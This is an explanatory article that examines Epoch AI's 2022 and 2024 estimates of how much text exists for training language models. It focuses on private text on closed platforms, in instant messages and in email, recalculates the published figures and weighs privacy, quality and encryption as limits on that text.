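# Epoch AI's estimates of private text for AI training

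## The question and Epoch's first answer in 2022

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It trains on trillions of words from web pages, books, news articles, scientific papers, computer code and forum posts. Developers have enlarged these training sets much faster than people write new text, which raises the question of when the supply will run short. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, has estimated the date twice, in a 2022 paper and its 2024 revision. Most of that work covers public text on the open web. People also write a great deal in messages, emails and closed groups, and Epoch's figures for this private text are much rougher.

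Developers usually measure training text in tokens. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as a single unit. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, puts the rate for English at about 0.8 words per token. The rate depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it is less settled for other languages. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers across languages, a Hindi token covers 9.3 bytes of text with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 1.7 bytes with the older GPT-2 tokenizer. For English, the newer tokenizers fit less than 10% more text into each token. Epoch measured text in words in 2022 and in tokens from 2024.

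The demand for text follows from scaling laws, empirical rules that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Under the rules current in 2022, the best size for a dataset grows with the square root of the computing budget, so a developer with a hundred times the computing power wants about ten times the text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) wrote that, on this view, more data accounted for around half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years. The largest text datasets had grown from about 100,000 words in 1992 to about a trillion in 2022, according to *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary of Epoch's research. They have kept growing since, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens.

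The text that exists at a given moment is a stock, and the text that people add in a year is a flow. If the flow enlarges the stock by a few percent a year while the largest dataset grows by more than half, the dataset will eventually be as large as the stock. The year when that happens is the date of exhaustion. In the 2022 paper's median estimates, the largest dataset held 2 trillion words and doubled every 15.8 months on the historical trend, while the total stock was 741 trillion words and grew by about 7% a year. At those rates, the 370-fold gap closes in about thirteen years, around 2035. Because demand compounds, even a large error in the stock changes the date only modestly. Ten times as much text would postpone it by about five years.

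Public text is text that anyone can read without an account or an invitation. Private text includes messages, email, posts behind a login, company documents and chats with AI systems. The total amount of text is a poor guide to how much one company can lawfully and technically obtain, especially when the text is private. Email, for example, is spread across the servers of rival firms, and contracts and privacy laws limit what each firm may do with it. Epoch AI later cited legal obstacles and this kind of fragmentation as reasons to expect little large-scale use of instant messages.

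### Five models of the total stock

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues built five models of the total stock of language data and combined them into an aggregate. They called the total stock "low-quality" data to distinguish it from a much smaller stock of books, papers and other selected text. The table gives their results in trillions of words.

| Model | Method | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
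| Recorded speech | Words per person, times the share that passes through a digital device, times person-years | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 |
| Internet users | Population, times the share online, times words per user | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 |
| Popular platforms | YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 | 121 to 1,460 |
| Indexed websites | Pages that search engines list, times words per page | 221 | 51.6 to 6,530 |
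| Common Crawl | New text in the monthly crawls of an open web archive | 96.2 | 44.5 to 284 |
| Aggregate | All five models combined | 741 | 68.5 to 71,300 |

The highest median is about 1,500 times the lowest, largely because the models measure different things. Common Crawl and the indexed websites consist of public web pages. The platform model starts from YouTube videos, tweets and blog posts, which are also public, and assumes that these make up 5% to 40% of the whole internet.

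The model of internet users includes private writing without separating it from public posts. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that each user produces between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year. They supported this range by noting that a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in half a year, and that someone who sends five ten-word text messages a day writes almost 20,000 words a year. The model is supposed to describe text uploaded to the internet, but they used phone messages to help set its scale. Its median stock and growth rate imply a flow of about 164 trillion words a year, or some 33,000 words for each of roughly five billion users.

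### The recorded-speech model

Only the recorded-speech model is meant to include private communication. Epoch assumes that each person speaks or writes between 5,000 and 20,000 words a day, or about half an hour to two hours of talk at 150 words a minute. It cites a study that found an average of about 16,000. It also assumes that between 0.5% and 50% of those words are "digitally recorded". Multiplying the daily words by the recorded share over a year gives a yearly flow per person, and multiplying that by the number of person-years in the period gives the stock.

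A footnote defines "recorded" loosely, as processed by a digital device, in a phone conversation, a text message or a video meeting. Most phone calls pass through digital equipment but leave no transcript, so the model counts a great many words that nobody kept. Its result is closer to the amount of text that would exist if someone had stored and transcribed everything than to a stock of text in the ordinary sense.

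The paper's stated range of 160,000 to 2.6 million words per person per year also does not match its printed inputs. The two low values give 5,000 × 365 × 0.5%, or about 9,100 words, and the two high values give 3.65 million. The paper does not explain the difference. A gap at the upper end is natural, since two independent quantities seldom reach their extremes together. The lower end is harder to explain because it is more than seventeen times the simple product. If the minimum share were 5% instead of 0.5%, and both inputs followed log-normal distributions, which spread evenly on a multiplicative scale, the combined range would be about 150,000 to 2.2 million, close to the stated one. A misplaced decimal point is therefore plausible, though only a guess. If 0.5% is correct, the midpoint of the recorded share falls from about 16% to 5%, and the model's stock shrinks to roughly a third.

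That correction would be small beside the model's other uncertainties. A stock of 146,000 trillion words growing at 5.2% a year implies about 7,600 trillion new words a year. For each of eight billion people, that is about 950,000 words a year, or 2,600 a day, equal to seventeen minutes of talk. An office worker with a phone and many video meetings could easily reach that figure, but it looks high as an average over all people, including infants. The growth rate also implies that the stock equals about nineteen years of new words at the current rate, so the model assumes the same habits back to around 2000, when far fewer people had a mobile phone.

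### How the authors read the range

The aggregate ranges from 68.5 trillion to 71,300 trillion words, a spread of about a thousandfold. The 90% ranges of the other four models all end at or below 6,530 trillion, so almost everything above that comes from recorded speech. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the high end came from "two highly theoretical models that we trust the least", evidently those for recorded speech and internet users.

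They interpreted the range by who could get hold of the text. A single rich company such as Google very likely has about 100 trillion words available, and all the major technology companies together have about 1,000 trillion. Humanity might produce about 10,000 trillion in a worldwide effort lasting several years, with practices such as recording every text message, phone call and video meeting. They placed those practices "very far outside the Overton window", the range of policies the public will accept.

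These levels are useful because they reflect the importance of access, but no calculation in the paper connects them to the five models. The figure for a company like Google nearly matches the median for Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download. Taken literally, it leaves almost no room for the mail and documents Google stores for its users. The figure for a worldwide recording effort is about a fifteenth of the recorded-speech median, although both are meant to cover messages, calls and meetings. Rounding to powers of ten can obscure large differences, and the authors presented the levels as an interpretation, not as results.

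The 2022 paper thus included private text in the upper end of an uncertainty range but did not estimate it separately. Readers cannot work out how many words people had sent by email, or how the stock of instant messages compared in size with that of phone calls. The paper's list of limitations also mentions that governments or large corporations might increase the supply of data through "widespread screen recording or mass surveillance", but it does not estimate how much data this would add.

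### The forecasts and their reception

The forecast that drew attention concerned high-quality data, which Villalobos and colleagues defined as text that has passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper, years of editing for a Wikipedia article, or upvotes for a web page shared on Reddit. The forecast did not depend on private text, because ordinary messages pass no such filter. Emails appear in a footnote on the usual sources of high-quality datasets, but not in the estimate. They put the stock of high-quality data at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. That was only a little over two doublings above the largest dataset of the time, and they concluded that developers would exhaust it before 2026.

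Epoch's 2022 paper estimated that all language data would run out by a median date of 2032 if datasets kept to their historical trend, or 2040 if growth in computing power determined their size. Together, the 90% ranges around those dates run from 2028 to 2049. The paper's key takeaways round this to between 2030 and 2050, while its conclusion says between 2030 and 2040. Of the paper's text forecasts, this is the only one that private communication could affect, because it uses the total stock of language data as its limit.

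Epoch heavily qualified both dates. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the summary on Epoch's website, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called it unrealistic to assume that trends in data use and production would continue without major gains in data efficiency. They polled some of Epoch's staff and took the geometric mean of the answers, which gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of models by 2040.

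The projected date for running out of high-quality text has since passed, and datasets are still growing. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are roughly 26 trillion words at the usual English ratio, well above the 17 trillion at the top of the 2022 range. Repeated or machine-written text may account for part of the excess, so the comparison does not prove that the estimate of human text was wrong. It does show that the "high-quality" category only weakly limited what developers would use. Jaime Sevilla, one of the paper's authors, told Semafor in April 2024 that broader kinds of data might be enough to continue the pace of scaling, and that Epoch had become "a bit more optimistic". Two months later, Epoch published a revised estimate in which public text would run out later.

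Wendy M. Grossman, who writes about privacy, raised the subject of private data early, in her column *Lost for words* (2022). She observed that companies were capturing ever more records of people's friendships, television viewing, travel and purchases, but that none of this helped with the shortage of training text because it could not teach a model to write like a person. She was plainly right about location logs, card payments and sensor readings. However, her list also includes interactions with friends on social media, and many of those are written conversations. Readers who discussed Epoch's summary online did not take up the point. They worried mainly that machine-written text would spread across the web and enter the training sets of later models.

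## How the 2024 revision counted closed platforms, messages and email

The 2024 revision replaced the single total for all language with separate counts. Villalobos and colleagues measured the public web and moved private text to a short appendix, with one calculation each for closed platforms, instant messages and email. The public stocks are the basis of comparison for the private ones. The table gives the public stocks in trillions of tokens, before any adjustment for quality or for training on the same text more than once.

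| Raw stock | Method | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Text in the open web archive | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | Pages in Google's index, times text per page | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | Yearly uploads by internet users, added up over time | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

To estimate the size of the indexed web, Epoch AI searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text it already knew. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that varies each of these inputs.

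The whole-web figure includes text behind logins. The authors started from an estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled it to other years by the number of internet users, and summed the results. They refer to the appendix on non-public text for the size of the yearly uploads, so the whole-web figure depends on the same platform statistics as the count of closed platforms.

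### Closed platforms

What Epoch calls a closed platform usually requires an account and shows little to unregistered visitors. Epoch chose three large ones, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. For each, it estimated how many tokens users write in a year and multiplied by the ten or twelve years for which the platform had been about its present size. It then divided the result by the platform's share of web traffic, assuming that a site with 2% of the traffic holds about 2% of the text. It did the same for Reddit, which is public and indexed, as a "sanity check". Stocks and totals in the table are in trillions of tokens, and the last column shows each stock recalculated from the inputs in the appendix.

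| Platform | Published stock | Share of traffic | Implied total | Stock from printed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 3.6% | 3,000 | 68 |
| Instagram | 8 | 1.5% | 580 | 2.8 to 5.6 |
| Twitter | 17 | 1.3% | 1,370 | 12 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.44% | 140 | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean | | | 760 | |

None of the four published stocks follows from its inputs. For Facebook, the inputs are three billion users who each write one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month. That makes 190 tokens per user per month and 6.8 trillion a year for the whole platform, but the published figure is 10 trillion. For Twitter, 300 million users posting 1.3 times a day at 7 tokens a post produce 1.0 trillion tokens a year, but the published figure is 1.5 trillion. Instagram's 66,000 posts a minute come to about 95 million a day, but the appendix gives "100 million per year". Even at the correct rate,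 posts of 8 to 16 tokens yield at most 0.56 trillion tokens a year, below the published 0.8 trillion.

The largest discrepancy is in the Reddit figures. The printed inputs, 60,000 posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens a day, give about 5 billion tokens a year, a fifteenth of the stated 75 billion. The cause is probably a missing zero. Epoch's source, *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), reported over 500,000 posts and 5 million comments a day by April 2019, which gives about 47 billion tokens a year. The dataset's archive of 652 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, which begins in 2005, holds about 150 billion tokens at Epoch's average lengths. Five more years at the 2019 rate would bring the total to some 385 billion. The published total of 600 billion is too high by less than a factor of two, so the main error seems to be in the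 printed text. The code Epoch published with the paper should show which rates the calculation used.

Some of these inputs are measurements. The average lengths of Facebook posts and comments come from a sample of 70,000 posts and 200,000 comments, which the authors concede may not be representative. The Reddit lengths come from several million items. The assumption of a constant user base is weaker. According to the blog Educating Silicon, which published an independent count of the world's text in May 2024, Facebook had 1.5 billion users in 2015, half as many as it has now.

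Educating Silicon's own estimates of the stock of text are close to Epoch's, at 140 trillion tokens for Facebook and 11 trillion for Twitter. The agreement on Twitter is meaningful because the inputs are also close, with 375 million human tweets a day in one count and 390 million in the other. The agreement on Facebook is mostly coincidence, because the inputs are very different. Educating Silicon extrapolates from a company statement about searchable posts to a total of 6 trillion posts averaging 17.5 words. Epoch's inputs imply about 360 billion posts over ten years, each more than twice as long, plus 1.8 trillion comments.

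Extrapolating from the platforms to the whole web assumes that text is proportional to traffic. If it were, the four platforms would imply similar totals for the web, but the highest total is 21 times the lowest. People visit Instagram largely to look at pictures. Google and YouTube attract far more traffic than any of the four, and most of their visitors write nothing that others will read. Villalobos and colleagues themselves treat growth in internet traffic as only an upper bound on the growth of the web, because most traffic is consumption. The amount of text also differs between similar sites. Educating Silicon puts the Chinese platform Weibo at 38 trillion tokens, more than three times its figure for Twitter, although the two are about the same age and have about as many daily users. Weibo posts are longer, and Chinese fits more meaning into each character.

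The 2024 revision averaged the four totals with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, which a single very low value pulls down sharply. Reddit's total is that low value, even though Reddit was included only as a check. Without it, the geometric mean of the three closed platforms is about 1,340 trillion tokens. Pooling the three, which together have 125 trillion tokens and 6.4% of the traffic, gives about 1,950 trillion. Recalculating the three stocks from the printed inputs, with 12 tokens for an Instagram post, lowers their geometric mean to about 790 trillion. Removing Reddit and recalculating the stocks therefore nearly cancel out, and the result is close to the published 760 trillion largely by coincidence.

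It is also unclear what the 760 trillion tokens cover. Dividing by a share of all web traffic gives an estimate of all text on the web, including public pages. The 2024 revision describes the figure that way when explaining the method, but then treats it as the size of the deep web, the part that search engines cannot reach. If the figure covers the whole web, subtracting the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web leaves only 250 trillion for closed platforms. The same subtraction from the whole-web figure of 3,100 trillion leaves about 2,600 trillion. That larger figure probably depends on Facebook, the only one of the four platforms whose yearly flow, scaled up by traffic, falls within the range of 180 to 500 trillion tokens. The revision describes its platform estimates as accurate "only up to an order of magnitude", and the tenfold gap between two of its results suggests that this is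 about right.

### Instant messages

The count of instant messages starts from a company announcement, *Say 👋 to Messenger*, in which Mosseri and Chudnovsky (2020) wrote that people sent more than 100 billion messages a day on Facebook's family of apps. The two men ran Instagram and Messenger, so they were well placed to know, but they did not explain what counted as a message. *A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content* is the source for the average length of a message. Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues (2018) copied message logs, without the text, from the phones of 111 students and found an average of 5.66 words per message across 6.4 million messages.

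Villalobos and colleagues converted 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens by multiplying by 0.8. A token is about 0.8 of a word, so they should have divided, which gives 7.1 tokens. They do divide in their email calculation, two paragraphs later in the same appendix, so the multiplication is a slip. Correcting it raises the yearly flow from 165 trillion to about 258 trillion tokens.

After estimating the yearly flow, the 2024 revision gives "a total stock over a quadrillion tokens" (more than 1,000 trillion) without stating the period it covers. A quadrillion tokens would take six years to accumulate at the revision's own yearly rate, or about four at the corrected rate. Either way, the stock exists only if companies or users have kept nearly every message for that long, and the appendix gives no evidence about how long they keep them.

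Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the average message length in an unusual group of students. All were between 18 and 34, and the researchers excluded people who had used WhatsApp for less than 20 days or belonged to fewer than ten groups. They recruited the students on campus in Israel, so many of the messages were presumably in Hebrew. Hebrew joins words such as "the" and "in" to the following noun, so the same message would contain more words in English. Epoch's ratio of words to tokens, however, comes from English web pages.

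Facebook's announcement leaves unclear whether the 100 billion messages were counted as sent or as received. A message to a group of ten counts once if sent messages are counted, but nine times if received messages are. Each student in the study sent about 38 messages a day and received 107, because more than half of the messages belonged to conversations among three or more people. If the 100 billion figure counts messages received, and people everywhere received 2.8 messages for each one they sent, only about 36 billion messages would be distinct. The corrected flow would then fall to about 93 trillion tokens a year. However, the announcement refers to messages people "send", which favors 100 billion distinct messages.

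Educating Silicon makes the opposite choice and starts from Meta's later figure of 140 billion messages a day, reported in 2023. It adds about 45 billion for WeChat, 8 billion for Apple's iMessage and 4 to 5 billion for Snapchat, for a total of roughly 200 billion. Meta's share would require each of its users to send 40 messages a day, which is too many according to the blog, so it treats the figures as messages received and halves them. At 5.85 words each, the remaining 100 billion messages a day amount to about 290 trillion tokens a year.

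That is close to Epoch's corrected flow, but Epoch's 100 billion covers messages on one company's apps in 2020, while the blog's 100 billion covers distinct messages on all the main apps about three years later. Epoch's input is also old. Meta (2026) reported 3.60 billion daily users across its apps in June 2026, 3% more than a year earlier.

The estimates of stock differ more than the estimates of flow. Educating Silicon assumes that companies store 75% of messages and that about three years of history survive, which amounts to a little over two years of full traffic, or 650 trillion tokens. Applying the same assumptions to Epoch's corrected flow gives about 580 trillion, well short of a quadrillion. The retention periods that Educating Silicon and Epoch use are both guesses.

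### Email

Villalobos and colleagues used the market research firm Radicati's figure of 300 billion emails received per day and rounded the yearly total to 100 trillion. They assumed that 10% of these are unique, since most emails are advertisements and newsletters sent to many people at once, and that a unique email has about 50 words. This gives 500 trillion words, or 625 trillion tokens.

This estimate covers a single year of text. The authors nevertheless compare it with the 760 trillion tokens of the deep web, which represent a decade or more of writing, and conclude that the two have the same order of magnitude. People often keep email longer than other messages. Five years of text at the same rate would come to about 3,100 trillion tokens, as much as Epoch's estimate for the whole web.

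All three inputs are uncertain. Educating Silicon found totals of around 350 billion emails a day repeated across the internet with no clear origin, and the most official-looking source gave no methodology. The 10% share is an assumption, which the authors call conservative. It implies 30 billion unique emails a day, or about six from each of five billion internet users. That seems high for personal writing, although many of these emails could be receipts and other automatic notices, each slightly different.

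The assumed length of 50 words per email fits poorly with the same paper's appendix on tokenizers, where Villalobos and colleagues report an average of 1,618 characters for 1,010 emails from the American energy company Enron. At 5.5 characters per word, including the space, that is about 290 words. Educating Silicon also assumes 50 words and, oddly, mentions the Enron emails in support. Both figures could be right if most emails are short and a few are very long, or if the longer ones contain quoted replies. But the total depends on the average length, which includes the long emails. Using 290 words would make the estimated yearly flow almost six times as large, though some of the extra text would be copies of earlier messages.

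Educating Silicon filters email much more strictly than Epoch but counts more years of it. It removes 85% of all email as spam, then 75% of the remainder because an email to several people is counted several times. That leaves 11 billion unique emails a day, under 4% of the original number and about two per internet user. (This calculation starts from 300 billion emails a day, not the 350 billion the blog mentions.) It then guesses that the average user has kept five years of email, which gives a stock of 1,200 trillion tokens.

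The table compares the two counts, with flows and stocks in trillions of tokens. Epoch's message flow is the published figure.

| | Messages, Epoch | Messages, Educating Silicon | Email, Epoch | Email, Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number per day | 100 billion | 200 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Share counted | All | Half | 10% | About 4% |
| Words per item | 5.66 | 5.85 | 50 | 50 |
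| Yearly flow | 165 | 290 | 625 | 240 |
| Years kept | About six, implied | Three, for 75% of messages | One, implied | Five |
| Stock | Over 1,000 | 650 | 625 | 1,200 |

Messages and email total about 1,600 trillion tokens in Epoch's count and 1,850 trillion in the blog's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch's larger stock of messages is partly offset by the blog's larger stock of email. Both differences arise mainly because the two estimates count different numbers of years. If Epoch counted five years of its email flow, its total would rise to more than 4,000 trillion.

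Neither count includes speech. Educating Silicon estimates that people say 1.9 trillion words a day on the phone, more than they write in messages and email combined, but it counts phone calls as zero because hardly anyone stores them. It estimates that messages and email amount to about 1% of the 115 trillion words people speak each day. Adding phone calls brings the share to less than 3%, near the bottom of the 0.5% to 50% range that Epoch assumed in 2022 for recorded words.

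In the main text of the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues add a quadrillion tokens from closed platforms, a quadrillion from instant messages and a similar amount from the indexed web to get a possible total of 3 quadrillion. This total is rounded up generously, since the median estimates for closed platforms and the indexed web, plus a quadrillion for messages, come to about 2.27 quadrillion. It also leaves out email, which could be the largest private stock if people keep it for several years.

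## Why Epoch concluded that private text would add little

Epoch based its judgment of private text on its forecast of when public text would run out. Villalobos and colleagues converted the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens into an effective stock of about 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is the amount of text developers could usefully train on if they discarded poor pages and reused the rest several times. They forecast that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence. They estimated that private text would delay that by about a year and a half.

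The conversion has two steps. Villalobos and colleagues first assumed that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on, a range based on filtering experiments. In one, Marion and colleagues (2023) got their best results with about a tenth of the original crawl. The second step raises the figure, because a model keeps learning when it trains on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had estimated that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original text. The highest values would take an impractical number of passes, so Epoch capped the gain at five times. A fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by about three for repetition, gives roughly 300 trillion.

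To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two forecasts. The first extends the past growth of training sets, which they measured on about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (95% range 0.27 to 0.48), or about 2.4-fold. The second applies the square-root rule of the scaling laws to the expected growth of computing power, so demand slows after about 2030. The largest known datasets in early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. The effective stock would be about 400 trillion by 2028, and at the historical rate datasets would take 4.2 years to grow fortyfold to that size. The median forecast for when they reach it is therefore 2028.

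Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the scaling laws recommend, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. This practice, called overtraining, uses up the stock of text sooner. Epoch estimated that overtraining by a factor of five would exhaust the stock in 2027, and by a factor of a hundred in 2025. Developers could still make progress for a while after that by enlarging their models on a fixed dataset, but Epoch expected the gains to level off after the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in computing power.

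### Working through the delay

If datasets grow by a constant factor each year, the time that extra text buys depends only on the ratio of the new stock to the old one:

years gained = log10(new stock / old stock) / 0.38

The size of today's datasets cancels out of the formula. The formula also uses raw stocks in place of effective ones, which assumes that filtering and repetition affect private text and web text equally. It ignores growth in the stock, which makes little difference at a few percent a year.

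Epoch's central values for the indexed web, closed platforms and instant messages add up to 2,270 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times the indexed web alone. For that total, the formula gives a delay of 1.7 years, close to the published 1.5 years, although Villalobos and colleagues do not show their calculation. With their rounder total of 3,000 trillion tokens, the delay is 1.3 years if the indexed web holds 1,000 trillion and 2.0 years if it holds 510 trillion.

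The appendix is less consistent. It states that closed platforms alone would delay a shortage by "a couple years", longer than the main text allows for platforms and messages together. The formula gives 1.0 year for the platforms. For messages, the appendix gives a delay of less than one year, which agrees with the formula.

Assuming much larger private stocks lengthens the delay only moderately. Suppose that closed platforms hold 1,340 trillion tokens (the mean without Reddit), that messages hold about 1,560 trillion after correcting Epoch's error in converting words to tokens, and that people have kept ten years of email at 625 trillion tokens a year. Together with the indexed web, that makes about 9,700 trillion tokens, nineteen times the web alone. At Epoch's growth rate, this stock would last 3.4 years longer than the web alone.

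### How fast datasets are growing

The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year came from models published up to early 2024. Epoch AI's online table of training datasets, with entries up to August 2025, shows that the trend held for another year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in April 2025, 2.4 times as many.

Several large open models released since Qwen3 have used less than its 36 trillion tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company continued training on another 15 trillion tokens, a mixture of text and other media, for its successor, Kimi K2.5. NVIDIA used about 20 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra, some of them machine-written, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* used 33 trillion. If Qwen3's dataset was still the largest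 disclosed in mid-2026, the size of the largest disclosed dataset had grown about 1.5-fold a year since Llama 3.

This is a partial view, because the companies with the strongest models generally keep their dataset sizes secret. Epoch's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which would be far above the trend. But Epoch probably inferred that number, since it matches the estimated training computation divided by the model's size. If so, it counts every pass over the same text.

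Epoch has published several growth rates. The page with the table gives 3.7-fold a year for language datasets, while *AI in 2030* (September 2025), an Epoch report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives 2.7-fold. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch expected the computing power used in training to keep growing about fourfold a year. Under the square-root rule, datasets would then double each year. The table applies each rate to the central stock and to the much larger one.

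| Yearly growth of datasets | Basis | Delay with 2,270 trillion tokens | Delay with 9,700 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold | Epoch's online table | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 2.7-fold | *AI in 2030* | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 2.4-fold | Epoch's 2024 paper | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 2.0-fold | Fourfold growth in computing power | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | Disclosed datasets, April 2024 to mid-2026 | 3.7 years | 7.3 years |

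Growth in demand therefore affects the delay more than the size of the private stock does. Epoch's total would have to more than quadruple, from 2,270 to 9,700 trillion tokens, to double the delay. Slowing annual dataset growth from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold would have a slightly larger effect, and recent disclosures make such a slowdown plausible. The estimate of "about a year and a half" is sound if datasets keep more than doubling every year, but too low if they don't.

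Slower growth in dataset size would also delay the need for private text, although that text would last longer once developers began using it. At 1.5-fold a year, a dataset of 36 trillion tokens would take more than five years to reach 300 trillion, so public text would last until about 2031.

### Privacy and law

Villalobos and colleagues thought even this estimate of the delay was too high and gave three reasons for discounting the private stock. The most prominent is that training on it would be "a grave violation of the privacy of the users", who wrote without expecting their words to train an AI model. They added that it would probably face legal challenges. In the paper's impact statement, they warned that a model could expose sensitive personal information to the people who use it.

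The moral argument is easy to follow, but the legal one has little support. The June 2024 paper cites no statute, court case or user agreement, and it does not distinguish companies that train on their own users' posts from those that buy or scrape posts. In an August 2024 report, Epoch AI judged that copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of public text by much, partly because individual writers would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and might lack the means to sue. People whose messages end up in a training set would face the same difficulties. Privacy law differs because regulators can often act without waiting for a victim to sue. This supports Epoch's conclusion, but the June paper does not make that argument.

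### Quality

Epoch's second reason is that social media posts are "probably" of substantially lower quality than web pages. Epoch cites no measurement for this. It is more cautious about instant messages, writing that their quality "is not well documented", so they might be much less useful than one would expect from their number.

By Epoch's definition, one dataset is higher quality than another if a model trained on it performs better at a similar dataset size. A direct test would be to train identical models on equal amounts of web text, messages and email and compare the results, but the paper cites no such test. The closest it comes is to remark that one would expect books or Wikipedia to make better training material than YouTube comments.

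Epoch had already been wrong once when it relied on this kind of intuition. In 2022 its researchers assumed that roughly half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, and Epoch raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Filtering might likewise find useful material in private text, such as long emails that explain a technical problem. Short messages are harder to use because a message of six words often makes sense only to someone who knows the people and the earlier conversation, and a filter cannot supply that context.

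Developers' decisions to exclude data are also weak evidence. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of a family of Norwegian models removed social media text from their training collection in 2024 and added news articles, which increased the collection from 25 billion to 51 billion tokens. The removal is consistent with a low opinion of social media text, but it doesn't show how much the removed posts were worth, because the developers made both changes together.

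If a private token is worth half a web token, the delay from platforms and messages falls from 1.7 years to 1.1 years. If it is worth a tenth, the delay falls to about four months.

### Fragmentation and encryption

Finally, Villalobos and colleagues argue that private text is spread across platforms with different owners, so a single training run is unlikely to include all of it. In the summary on Epoch's website, they add that these owners have competing interests. The argument is convincing for a developer that owns no platform, since it might get no private text.

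The argument that private text would add little is weaker for Meta. Facebook and Instagram account for 108 trillion of the 125 trillion tokens that Epoch counted on the three closed platforms, and the entire estimate for instant messages comes from Meta's apps. On the published figures, Meta alone would have about 1,100 trillion private tokens. Adding them to the indexed web would delay running out of training text by 1.3 years, most of the delay the whole industry could gain by pooling its text.

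Most of that advantage depends on whether Meta can read the messages. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipients' devices have the keys to unscramble it, so the company carrying the message cannot read it or train on it. WhatsApp has encrypted personal messages this way by default since 2016, and Meta began making it the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. China's WeChat does not use end-to-end encryption, nor do ordinary email services, whose operators can technically read the emails they store.

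Villalobos and colleagues do not discuss encryption, though it affects their largest source of private text. They cite a TechCrunch report from October 2020 that WhatsApp was delivering roughly 100 billion messages a day. They used the same number for all of Meta's apps, which suggests that most of the messages they counted were already encrypted. The messages are still readable on users' phones, but a company would need users to hand them over or would have to train its model on the phones.

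Without instant messages, only the 1.0 year from closed platforms remains. Meta would lose much more, because its 108 trillion tokens from Facebook and Instagram equal less than three months of the indexed web's growth. Encryption is therefore a stronger reason than fragmentation to discount messages, and unlike the argument from quality, it does not depend on an untested guess.

### Private text in Epoch's later work

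In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues first list private text among three "particularly promising" ways around a shortage, along with machine-written text and learning from other kinds of data, such as images. In the conclusion, they keep the other two but replace private text with better data efficiency. They are more favorable about its value in the impact statement, where they write that text from social media and messaging apps could be "a significant and valuable resource", but they warn that the risks may outweigh the benefits.

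In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated the stock of text at about 500 trillion tokens, or as much as 3,000 trillion with private data. According to a note, the researchers multiplied the stock by five for repeated training and divided it by five for poor quality, so the two adjustments cancel in the median. As a result, the same web text that counted as 300 trillion effective tokens in June counted as 500 trillion in August. If the adjustments also cancel in the higher figure, a private token counts as much as a web token, despite the doubts about quality in the earlier paper.

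Epoch left the 3,000 trillion tokens of private text out of its projection. It did add images and video, at about 22 tokens for each picture or second of film, which came to some 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in every input, Epoch projected 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030. In another note, it classes personal correspondence with "more exotic sources of data", such as recordings of what people do on their devices, and acknowledges that these might allow further gains.

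In a note on audio, Epoch also says that private collections of recordings are probably larger than public ones. It gives the example of 7 billion WhatsApp voice notes a year, with a total of 1 trillion to 10 trillion seconds over ten years. At an ordinary speaking rate, transcripts would add only 3 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, a small amount. But 7 billion a year is only a few voice notes per WhatsApp user, and the figure may well be daily. If so, the transcripts would be 365 times as long and could exceed Epoch's whole estimate for written messages, though encryption would protect them too.

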